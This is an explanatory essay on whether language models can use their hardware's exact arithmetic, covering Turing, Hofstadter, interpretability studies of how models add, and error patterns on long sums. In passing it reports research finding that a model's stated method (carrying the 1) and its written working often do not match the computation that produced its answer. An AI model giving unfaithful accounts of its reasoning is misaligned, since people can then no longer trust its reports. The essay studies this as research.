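# Whether an AI model can use the abilities of the hardware it runs on

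## The question, and the layers between a model and its chip

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by producing the next small piece, adding it to the passage and repeating. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that are fixed once training ends. The program runs on hardware, meaning chips and memory, which adds, stores and copies more exactly than any person can. The model generally does not inherit that exactness. For example, a model that answers a long sum straight away can get a digit wrong even though the chip has made no mistake. We can therefore ask, for each ability of the hardware, whether the model can use it and, if so, how.

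A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often word fragments or groups of digits. It chooses each new token with a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts about two operations per weight for every token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion operations per token. This is a slight undercount. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same rule, credits it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), and notes that it omits the multiplications inside attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier positions in the text and combines information from them. The number of these multiplications grows with the length of the text.

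The model performs about three trillion operations to add 34957 and 70764, if the question and its instructions take 20 tokens and the answer takes two. The chip could add the two numbers with a single machine instruction.

The sum comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where it appears in a sample dialogue with an unseen player who might be a machine. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721, so the answer is missing the carry from the tens into the hundreds. Turing doesn't comment on the error. It may be a misprint, but a later passage about deliberate mistakes makes it more likely that he meant it as a joke.

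Turing also distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion, which explains most of what is puzzling about this case. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, and a machine can make one even when every part of it works. Barring a fault, a model that writes 105621 has made an error of conclusion. The chip carried out all three trillion operations as its designers intended, including the small roundings that go with floating-point numbers, the format in which chips store and combine a model's numbers, but together those operations were a poor method of addition.

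### From the text down to the chip

Six layers separate the typed question from the circuits: text, tokens, activations, weights, serving software and chip instructions. The important properties of each layer are how much of the next one down it can read and how much it can change.

Text is the string of characters that a person types. A small program cuts it into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number. A common scheme groups digits in threes from the left, so that 34957 becomes 349 and 57, and 70764 becomes 707 and 64. The text affects the layers below only by determining which tokens they receive. Loeber explains in *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic* that the usual encodings represent text as one long line, which loses the layout of a sum. Three numbers that a pupil would write in a column reach the model end to end, so the school method requires matching the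 digits at positions 8, 17 and 26, then those at 7, 16 and 25, and so on. A model's context is the set of tokens it can attend to while producing the next one.

Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. The first activations are a list of numbers looked up for each token. The forward pass transforms them in stages, and the last stage produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Changing the prompt changes the activations, but no token can set a chosen activation to a chosen value. Very little of the information in the activations gets back to the level of tokens, because each pass yields only one choice of token. A model may still write something true about its internal state, which counts as introspection if the report depends causally on that state, but it has no readout of the numbers themselves.

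The forward pass multiplies activations by weights, and everything the network computes depends on those weights. But no step in the pass copies out a weight as a number the model could quote, or overwrites one. A separate program adjusts the weights during training, and they don't change in ordinary use.

The weights are a file and do not run by themselves. The serving software, the ordinary programs that load a model, run it on the hardware and pass on its output, reads this file and arranges the multiplications. It can copy, replace or delete the weights, but the weights cannot alter the software, just as the figures in a spreadsheet cannot rewrite the spreadsheet program. The model can affect the software only through its output, at the top of the stack. The software reads the tokens the model produces, and a programmer can make it act on them.

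The lowest layer is the chip's instructions. In Turing's example, the code 6809430217 makes a machine add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in the second position. The final 17 selects addition. Modern instructions have a different format but are the same kind of thing. A model's weights are contents of the storage positions, separate from the instructions, which the serving software supplies.

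That software performs exact addition all the time. It adds one to its token count at each step and gets the count right, even when the model it is running makes a carrying error. This bookkeeping also takes very little computation. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) describes a system that alternates calls to a language model with ordinary program steps, such as parsing and running code, and counts the operations in those steps as negligible compared with the model's.

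### Why the adder is out of reach

An operation can take place inside a system that has no way to call on it. To call on an operation, the system has to choose the numbers, apply the operation to them and get the result back in a usable form. A forward pass can't do the first of these, because the chip multiplies activations by weights, and the number 34957 is not among them. Whatever represents it is spread across the many activations for the tokens 349 and 57. The model doesn't choose the instructions either. In a standard network, the serving software issues the same kinds of multiplication whether the prompt is a sum or a request for a sonnet. Some models do select which groups of weights to use for each token, but they can't select the chip's integer adder this way.

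The same is true of a word processor, which raises no question about minds. The chip does a lot of exact arithmetic to place characters on the screen, but typing a sum into a document doesn't produce a total unless a programmer has written a feature that reads the digits and sends them to the chip's adder.

Turing's paper gives a more general reason. Digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program can mimic any machine that moves between a limited number of definite states, including one that adds badly. An exact machine can therefore run an inexact one without contradiction.

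A network can still add correctly. Multiplications and additions are well suited to building arithmetic, and with the right weights the activations can carry out the sum. But such a network has rebuilt addition at its own level from a great many of the chip's operations, instead of using the chip's adder directly on the numbers.

### Two old expectations

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be found out at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. The objection and Turing's reply both depend on the machine being able to get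 the right answer, whether or not it gives it.

That was reasonable for a machine whose programmers had written out its method of adding. But in the same passage Turing made an exception for a machine that drew conclusions by scientific induction, that is, by generalising from cases. He expected such a method to produce wrong results sometimes. A language model that learned addition from examples is much closer to this second machine.

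The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In a list of questions and speculations, Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered that perhaps it would not. People consist of hardware that does elaborate calculations, but nobody can load a grocery bill into their own neurons to get the total. As Hofstadter wrote elsewhere in the book, "you have access to your thoughts but not to your neurons". An intelligent program might be cut off from its circuits in the same way.

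Hofstadter's second reason was that an intelligent program would hold the number 2 as a full concept, with all its associations, and not merely as a pair of bits, which would slow its addition. This reason has held up less well than the first, because a language model answers a sum about as quickly as it writes any other few tokens. But its roundabout method takes a huge number of operations and occasionally produces a wrong digit. Hofstadter also foresaw the obvious remedy of giving the program a pocket calculator or building one into it, but warned that combining a fallible intelligence with a reliable calculator need not make a reliable whole.

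### The forum debate of 2016

The disagreement came up again shortly before today's kind of language model existed. A user named leplen posted *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* on the discussion forum LessWrong on 20 January 2016, according to the listing on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. The post drew 22 comments.

Leplen objected to the habit of assuming that any imagined AI could do everything computers can, such as recall perfectly, multiply five-digit numbers instantly, and beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Leplen pointed out that a hobbyist can build a circuit for basic arithmetic in a weekend, yet people spend years learning the same operations and remain slow and unreliable at them. Leplen attributed this to the way people learn, first by visual pattern matching and then by storing results as a sort of verbal look-up table, and thought the difference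 between neurons and transistors had almost nothing to do with it. If learning systems in general force new skills into whatever framework they already have, a digital mind that learned other things first might end up doing arithmetic in as convoluted a way as people do.

This is thin evidence about people, and leplen admitted to relying on personal experience and a cursory look at the literature. But the argument about machines depends only on the premise that the system has to learn arithmetic, which holds for a language model unless somebody supplies the arithmetic in another way.

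Most of the good replies to *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* dispute that premise. One commenter thought it trivial to link a digital mind to a calculator program. Another had always assumed that an AI would have access to a mathematical co-processor and would need to understand only what the output represented, not how the hardware produced it. A third distinguished learned neural networks, which might well be bad at arithmetic, from programs that recognise themselves as programs and can modify their own code. Such self-modifying programs would resemble a human programmer with a calculator and a computer.

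The best answer to the calculator proposal was that people have calculators too, so being digital gives the AI no natural advantage except perhaps a faster connection. That seems right, but the speed and closeness of the connection may matter a lot. Another commenter argued that a calculator the AI used constantly would, for practical purposes, be part of the AI.

In a separate exchange about learning, one participant remarked that addition was so hard for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, that researchers used it as a standard test. Another answered that such networks could end up much better at addition than people, and the first replied that this had taken engineering effort. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, a survey from the same year, supports both points. It describes Neural Turing Machines, networks that learn to read from and write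 to an attached memory. These could store and repeat a long sequence, imitate a look-up table and, to some extent, sort numbers, but they could not add or multiply, even though the chips running them added correctly. A later design, the Neural GPU, overcame this limitation.

### What the lists of digital advantages contain

Writers on future AI had by then listed the advantages a digital mind would have over a human one, and their lists are more careful than the habit leplen complained of. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorts the advantages into four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation (including the ability to copy a mind or share its skills), and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten, ranging from the speed of the computing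 elements to the ease of editing and duplicating software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list. Neither list includes exact arithmetic. The closest point is Bostrom's remark that a digital brain might gain some efficiency from reliable, high-precision components.

Several of the entries are things that other people or programs can do to a mind from outside. The clearest example is copying, in which the serving software duplicates a file. The model needs no skill for this and doesn't even have to detect it.

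A language model benefits only partly from its chip's speed. A neuron peaks at about 200 signals a second, compared with about two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, according to the AI Impacts excerpt, and anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. A faster chip makes a language model answer sooner, but it doesn't add stages to a forward pass, which has a fixed number (80 in Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights). To take more steps in sequence, the model has to write a chain of thought, which consists of intermediate steps written as tokens before the answer. Each token adds another forward pass.

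The same caution applies to memory. Bostrom warned that comparing human working memory directly with the amount of RAM in a computer would be misleading. He still expected digital minds to have larger working memories, and thought that new algorithms, which someone would have to develop, might exploit the hardware's fast serial processing.

Sotala writes that hardware advantages depend on hardware improving, copying depends on having enough machines, and nearly everything else depends on minds being easy enough to modify. A digital mind with access to its source code could change how it thinks, but only if it understood its own architecture well enough to know which changes made sense, and that would be hard for a model made up of seventy billion learned numbers.

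### Four routes from the machine to the model

An ability of the machine can reach a model in four ways, and the 2016 commenters had between them hit on most of these.

The first is *by default*. The model has the benefit because it runs on a computer, with no further training, design or connection. Faster answers on a faster chip and the possibility of exact copies both come by default, but the ability to add does not.

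A model gains an ability *by training* when its weights come to implement a procedure that does the task. The dispute over recurrent networks was about this kind of ability. When such a model adds, its activations compute the sum by whatever method training produced, and that method may work on some numbers and fail on others.

It arrives *by construction* when engineers build the operation into the network. They may insert a component that adds exactly, like the co-processor in the forum reply, or use compiled weights, which they compute from a program's specification instead of letting the network learn them from data. The operation can then be exact, but the rest of the network still has to pass it the right numbers and use the result correctly.

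The last route is *by tool*. The model writes a tool call, which is text that other software recognises as a request. That software carries out the request and returns the result as text. This time the chip's own adder works on 34957 and 70764 as numbers, because an ordinary program has read the digits and issued the instruction. If the request is to run code, the software often runs it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Hofstadter's warning still applies, since a model can put the wrong sum in its request or miscopy the right total.

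The self-modifying program from the forum combines these routes rather than adding a fifth. To rewrite its own code or weights, a model first needs some access to them, which in practice means a tool. It then uses that access to change its training or its construction. The routes also differ in who can remove the abilities they provide. An operator can withdraw a calculator by changing a few lines of the serving software, but an ability gained through training remains in every copy of the weights.

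## How trained networks do arithmetic, and where they go wrong

An ordinary language model learns to add because it is trained to predict text, and some of that text contains sums. Researchers then have to work out what method it learned, mainly by recording and altering its activations while it works on a problem.

Most of this research uses small sums, because a model can answer them in one forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that anyone can download, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it answers 36 + 59 by choosing a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of them right. Two older models of similar size, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, scored 80.5% and 77.2%.

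### The path of a sum through the layers

Each stage of the network, or layer, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. The MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the activations at its position and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to those activations.

The tokens 36 and 59 start at separate positions. In the middle layers, a few attention heads (the units that make up the attention step) copy information about both numbers to the last position, which holds the equals sign. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads account for about 84% of the heads' total contribution. The MLPs in the later layers then turn the two numbers into an answer.

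Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced this path by activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified this way reproduced 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given quantity from the activations. The probes could predict the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from about halfway through the network.

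Researchers largely agree on this but disagree about what the late MLPs do with the two numbers they receive.

### Rough size and last digit

The best-known account describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises them for general readers. The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the total and another that works out its last digit exactly. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one component that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table.

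The two paths together can determine the answer. If one puts the total between 90 and 98 and the other gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer, as long as the range still includes 95 but not 85 or 105.

A pupil would add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1 into the next column. Haiku's method doesn't seem to need that step, because the rough estimate already covers both numbers in full. When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the 1. Anthropic warns that its analysis captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that its tools may introduce artefacts, so the two paths are probably real but may not be the whole mechanism.

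### Numbers as points on circles

A network that adds this way needs activations that record both "about 36" and "ends in 6". Kantamneni and Tegmark found a representation in GPT-J that records both. They ran the model on the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns in the activations that repeat as the number grows. The clearest ones repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10 has the same value for 6, 16 and 36, so it records the last digit. Their description of the representation also includes a pattern that repeats every 100 numbers and a component that grows with the number.

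A repeating pattern is a position on a circle, and a circle combined with steady growth makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. In their model, the activations for a number *a* are a fixed matrix applied to nine values:

*a*, and then cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The researchers tested this by patching the fitted helix into the network in place of the real activations. The helix restored most of the real activations' push towards the right answer, scoring 7.21 compared with 8.34 on the researchers' scale.

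Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle of 10, each step of one is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The full calculation for 36 + 59 looks like this:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

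Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the small circles, which the circle of 100 appears to make redundant, are there because large circles are imprecise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100, compared with 36° on the circle of 10 and 180° on the circle of 2. If noise moves the reading on the circle of 100 by up to 15° either way, a total of 95 could be read as anything from 91 to 99. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, 5, which leaves only 95.

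This is very close to what Anthropic found in Haiku. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described the same split, in which slowly repeating patterns approximate the size of the answer and fast ones determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and those in layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that forms the total. They suspect the network uses a trigonometric identity, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other.

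### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the paper behind Goodfire's article, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. It represents the months on a circle of 12, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places round that circle. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

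Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Each belongs to a group that works on one circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off all 28, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off the rest of the neurons in that MLP instead reduced accuracy only to 86%, and most of the new errors came from sums where both numbers were large.

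Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two readings of the activations, which is the kind of operation the identity needs. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from each number. For example, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting number is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the amount to add is one more than a multiple of 5. On plain sums, however, every neuron's readings mix both numbers, so the exact arithmetic is still unclear.

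They also moved activations between tasks. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer February, and patching the other way made it answer 14. The second kind of patch also showed that when the model gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, it had often computed 30 correctly but failed to convert it to a month. This happened in 63% of the patches from wrongly answered questions.

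### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined nearly the same model, Llama 3 8B, and found something much less orderly than a clock. They call it a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules with no overall procedure. In their example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as the first being even, and pass this information to later layers. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they give 158 the highest score.

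For each operation, 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the right answers, and 91% of these fitted one of the types of rule the researchers had defined. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems it should apply to by 29% on average, from a baseline of 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because the remaining rules still contributed to the right answer. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular problem, across several types, did much more harm, and in Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This was true at every stage of training the researchers checked, so the rules did not replace an earlier, better method.

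The problems the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than the ones it solved, so its errors did not come from a lack of relevant rules. But the combined support those neurons gave the right answer was slightly weaker.

This fits a result in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025). The paper tested a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on a set of problems, half of which the model had answered wrongly. A probe could read the first digit of the *correct* three-digit total from the model's late activations more than 90% of the time. Comparing that digit with the one the model was about to write also predicted its mistakes with over 90% accuracy. The probe more likely sharpens partial, noisy information that the network doesn't fully use, and the paper does not claim that the network holds a clean copy of the right answer.

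Models seem to use the same kind of mechanism outside the four basic operations. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The answers looked more like the result of weighing two clues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, than of converting to a common unit. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two quantities were close.

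### One circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons sensitive to the digits in just one column and found largely separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds. This is more order than the bag of heuristics suggests. It is surprising in Llama 3, where 347 is a single token and nothing in the input divides it into digits.

In their main test, Baeumel and colleagues gave the model 347 + 231, which it normally answers with 578. They replaced the activations of its units-digit group with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773. The model then answered 573, with the last digit of 773 and the first two digits of 578.

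The swap works only some of the time. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. In the 70-billion-weight version, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

None of these problems involves carrying. In a further experiment, the units group came from a sum that does carry, 347 + 415. If that group also supplied the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The model mostly shifted towards 572 instead, which has the new units digit but not the carry. Some other part of the network must therefore handle carries.

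### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. If a neuron fires when the total is even, Nikankin and colleagues call it a heuristic, Feucht and colleagues call it part of the circle of 2, and Baeumel and colleagues place it in the units group, noting the overlap with the heuristics. All three teams reject the idea that the model looks up whole sums in memory, and also the idea that it works through the columns from right to left as a pupil would.

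Other differences are harder to reconcile, including the number of neurons involved. Feucht and colleagues credit 28 neurons with most of one layer's computation, while Nikankin and colleagues need 200 in each of 16 layers. The digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues include about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer they cover. The tasks explain part of this difference, since Feucht and colleagues added numbers only up to 100 and the others went up to three-digit numbers. The cut-offs the researchers chose also explain part of it.

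The carrying experiment gives more direct evidence that the model handles digits separately, at least for three-digit sums. If the model instead combined a rough size with an exact last digit, and the swap changed only the last digit, to 2, the rough size would still be near 578. The model should then have favoured 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is, but it favoured 572. However, the swapped groups are so large that swapping them probably disturbs the estimate of size as well.

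It also matters whether the model has an algorithm that works on new cases or only a set of rules that covers the common ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the 28 neurons as a truly general and reliable algorithm, and argues that they justify trusting the model on untested examples as long as it keeps using them. It is fair to call the algorithm general, since the same neurons are used for sums, months and hours. Its reliability is more doubtful, because the experiments stop at 100 + 100, and when Feucht and colleagues patched 14 into a sum, the model sometimes answered 114.

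The interventions show that these parts matter, because removing them damages the answers and swapping them changes the answers in ways the researchers predicted. The mechanism found so far may still be incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to control the model's answers through them, which suggests that other parts of the network counteracted the change.

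The largest gap in this account is how models carry. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read from the activations whether a column received a carry. But when Dalton swapped activations between problems with opposite carries to try to change only one digit of the answer, direct swaps failed in all 64 attempts. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The carry may be spread over many places or stored in a more complex form, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

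### Longer numbers

Apart from some of Dalton's, the sums so far have had totals of about three digits or fewer. The model has to write longer answers over several tokens, starting with the leftmost digits. This reverses the order of the school method, so the model has to account for any carry from the digits to the right before it writes the first digit.

Networks make more mistakes on longer numbers, even when the rule stays the same. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained several small models on 50,000 sums each. The models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed within a few digits beyond those lengths. Commercial models were trained on many more lengths, so their accuracy declines more gradually.

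The most detailed study of that decline is *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), from Google. *AI-rithmetic* tested each model on 10,000 random sums of two numbers of equal length, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The marking was lenient, ignoring commas and accepting a reply that gave two numbers if either was right.

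The version that could run code did much better than the rest, though it still made some errors. All the other models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, with some models doing better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

Bie and colleagues then sorted the errors. In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456, or 5679006. They counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

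The other main type of error is a *borderline carry*, in which the model fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, or carries from one that adds up to 9. For instance, it might answer 10 + 19 with 39, carrying from the units column even though it adds up to only 9. The wrong answer in Turing's dialogue, 105621, is missing a carry, but it isn't a borderline error because the column that should have supplied the carry adds up to 12.

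These two types account for most of the mistakes of every model:

| Developer | Model | Share of errors due to misalignment or a borderline carry |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved borderline carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct total and occasionally had thousands of digits.

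It makes sense that carries fail when a column adds up to 9 or 10. A network that works partly by estimating size will have the most difficulty there, because a small error in the estimate changes whether it carries. Nobody has yet traced a borderline error in one of these large models back to its neurons, so this link between the two lines of research is only plausible.

### The three-digit token effect

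Misalignment is more clearly connected to how text is split into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so a 35-digit number becomes eleven full tokens and a twelfth with only two digits. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 is more accurate, especially on long numbers, when the number of digits is a multiple of three and every token is full.

Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 follow the same three-digit cycle. OpenAI's published token scheme groups digits in threes. Anthropic doesn't publish its scheme, but its token-counting service counts one token for every three digits or part of three, which suggests a similar one. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, don't show this cycle. Digits are most often misaligned by three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and by one place in Gemini and Gemma.

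However, the models that use one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may help a model align numbers because there are fewer tokens to match up, and may do harm only when their lengths vary. Bie and colleagues also cite Singh and Strouse, who improved GPT-4's accuracy by using separators to make it group digits from the right, as in 34,957.

### How small error rates add up

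A simple model fits the carry errors well. If the network gets each borderline carry wrong with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the rest of the sum, then it gets a sum with *n* borderline carries right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. If the network gets one in a hundred borderline carries wrong (*p* = 0.01), it gets 0.99^15, or about 86%, of these sums right. If *p* is 0.05, it gets 46% right. To get 99% of them right, it would have to get fewer than one borderline carry in a thousand wrong.

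Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They chose *p* to match each model's overall error rate, so only the position of the first error tests the prediction. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly *i* carries right before the first mistake is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The observed pattern was often close to this, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last borderline carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits.

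We would expect independent errors from a network that estimates each column separately, whereas a wrong rule would fail on the same kind of column every time. Because the errors are independent, addition doesn't break down at any particular length. Better training can lower *p*, so that the model is usually right on longer sums, but for any fixed *p* above zero it will almost certainly get a long enough sum wrong.

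### What written working adds

A chain of thought should help a great deal. It adds forward passes and puts each carry into the text, where attention can reach it, so later steps don't need to estimate it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a tiny model of 86 million weights on worked examples that follow an Indonesian teaching method. The method works from left to right, which suits the order in which a model writes. The model got more than 80% of new problems right. Later in training, it also began to produce some intermediate results without writing out the steps.

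General-purpose models benefit less consistently from written working. Dalton compared answers with and without working on sums of up to six digits. Working raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in the final version of Olmo-3-7B, but produced no statistically significant gain in the two earlier versions. The earlier versions also did better when Dalton gave them the final version's working to continue from, so that working was itself better. These comparisons exclude cases where the model never finished, which were common at six digits.

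Barman and colleagues tested much longer sums on downloadable models with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when it answered directly and 14% when it wrote out its steps in its own way. It got 39% when the prompt supplied an exact procedure: take the last digit of each number, add them with the carry, record the result and repeat.

Even then, the model was not really following the procedure. It removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but it recorded the right carry at only 49.4% of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same digit. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the total that its written steps led to. On 55900 + 40560, for example, the steps led to 100000, but the model gave the correct answer, 96460.

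A model can write out its working and give the right answer without having got the answer from that working. The extra forward passes it runs while writing may help by themselves. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler tokens, which contain no working, improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication.

A model can also set up a calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues asked models to turn a word problem into a formula and then apply the formula to new quantities. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the correct formula more than 85% of the time. It got 59.3% of the final answers right with ordinary quantities, but 2.3% when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

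These percentages don't measure the strongest models of late 2026. The commercial models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2025 or earlier, and Barman and colleagues and Dalton tested models much smaller than the leading ones. It is also unclear to what extent the models in *AI-rithmetic* answered without working. The prompt rules out visible steps, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they reply, and the paper does not state how much hidden reasoning the tests allowed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* gives a rough limit for newer models in multiplication, which is harder than addition. Without written reasoning, most of them solve over 90% of problems with three-digit numbers, but even the frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers.

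## Exact computation built into a network

Frontier models fail at five-digit multiplication without written reasoning either because no set of weights could make such a network do it, or because suitable weights exist and training doesn't find them. Most of the evidence suggests the problem is training. Instead of relying on training, designers can calculate the weights themselves or connect the network to a calculator.

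### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of stages, so a longer problem gets more parallel computation, through its extra tokens, but no more sequential steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) formalizes this by proving that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided the network's numbers are not unrealistically precise. The circuit can get wider for longer inputs but not deeper. Its gates do ordinary logic and can also check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits solve TC0.

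Addition stays within this limit, even though a carry can run through every column. In 455 + 547, the units add up to 12 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so the carry from the units turns both 9s into 10s and the total is 1002. A circuit can work out every carry at once, instead of one column at a time as a pupil would. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. The circuit checks this for all the columns in parallel and then adds in the carries, which takes the same number of stages however long the numbers are. Chip designers use the same method to make fast adders. Multiplication is within the limit too, because gates that can count can add up many rows of digits at once.

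A problem probably lies outside TC0 if each step depends on the one before and there is no shortcut. Examples include tracking the order of five objects through a long list of swaps and running an arbitrary computer program. The only doubt comes from the assumption, which complexity theorists generally make, that fixed-depth circuits are weaker than step-by-step computation. The theorem is also about handling inputs of every length, so it doesn't rule out a reasonably deep network handling a list of ten swaps.

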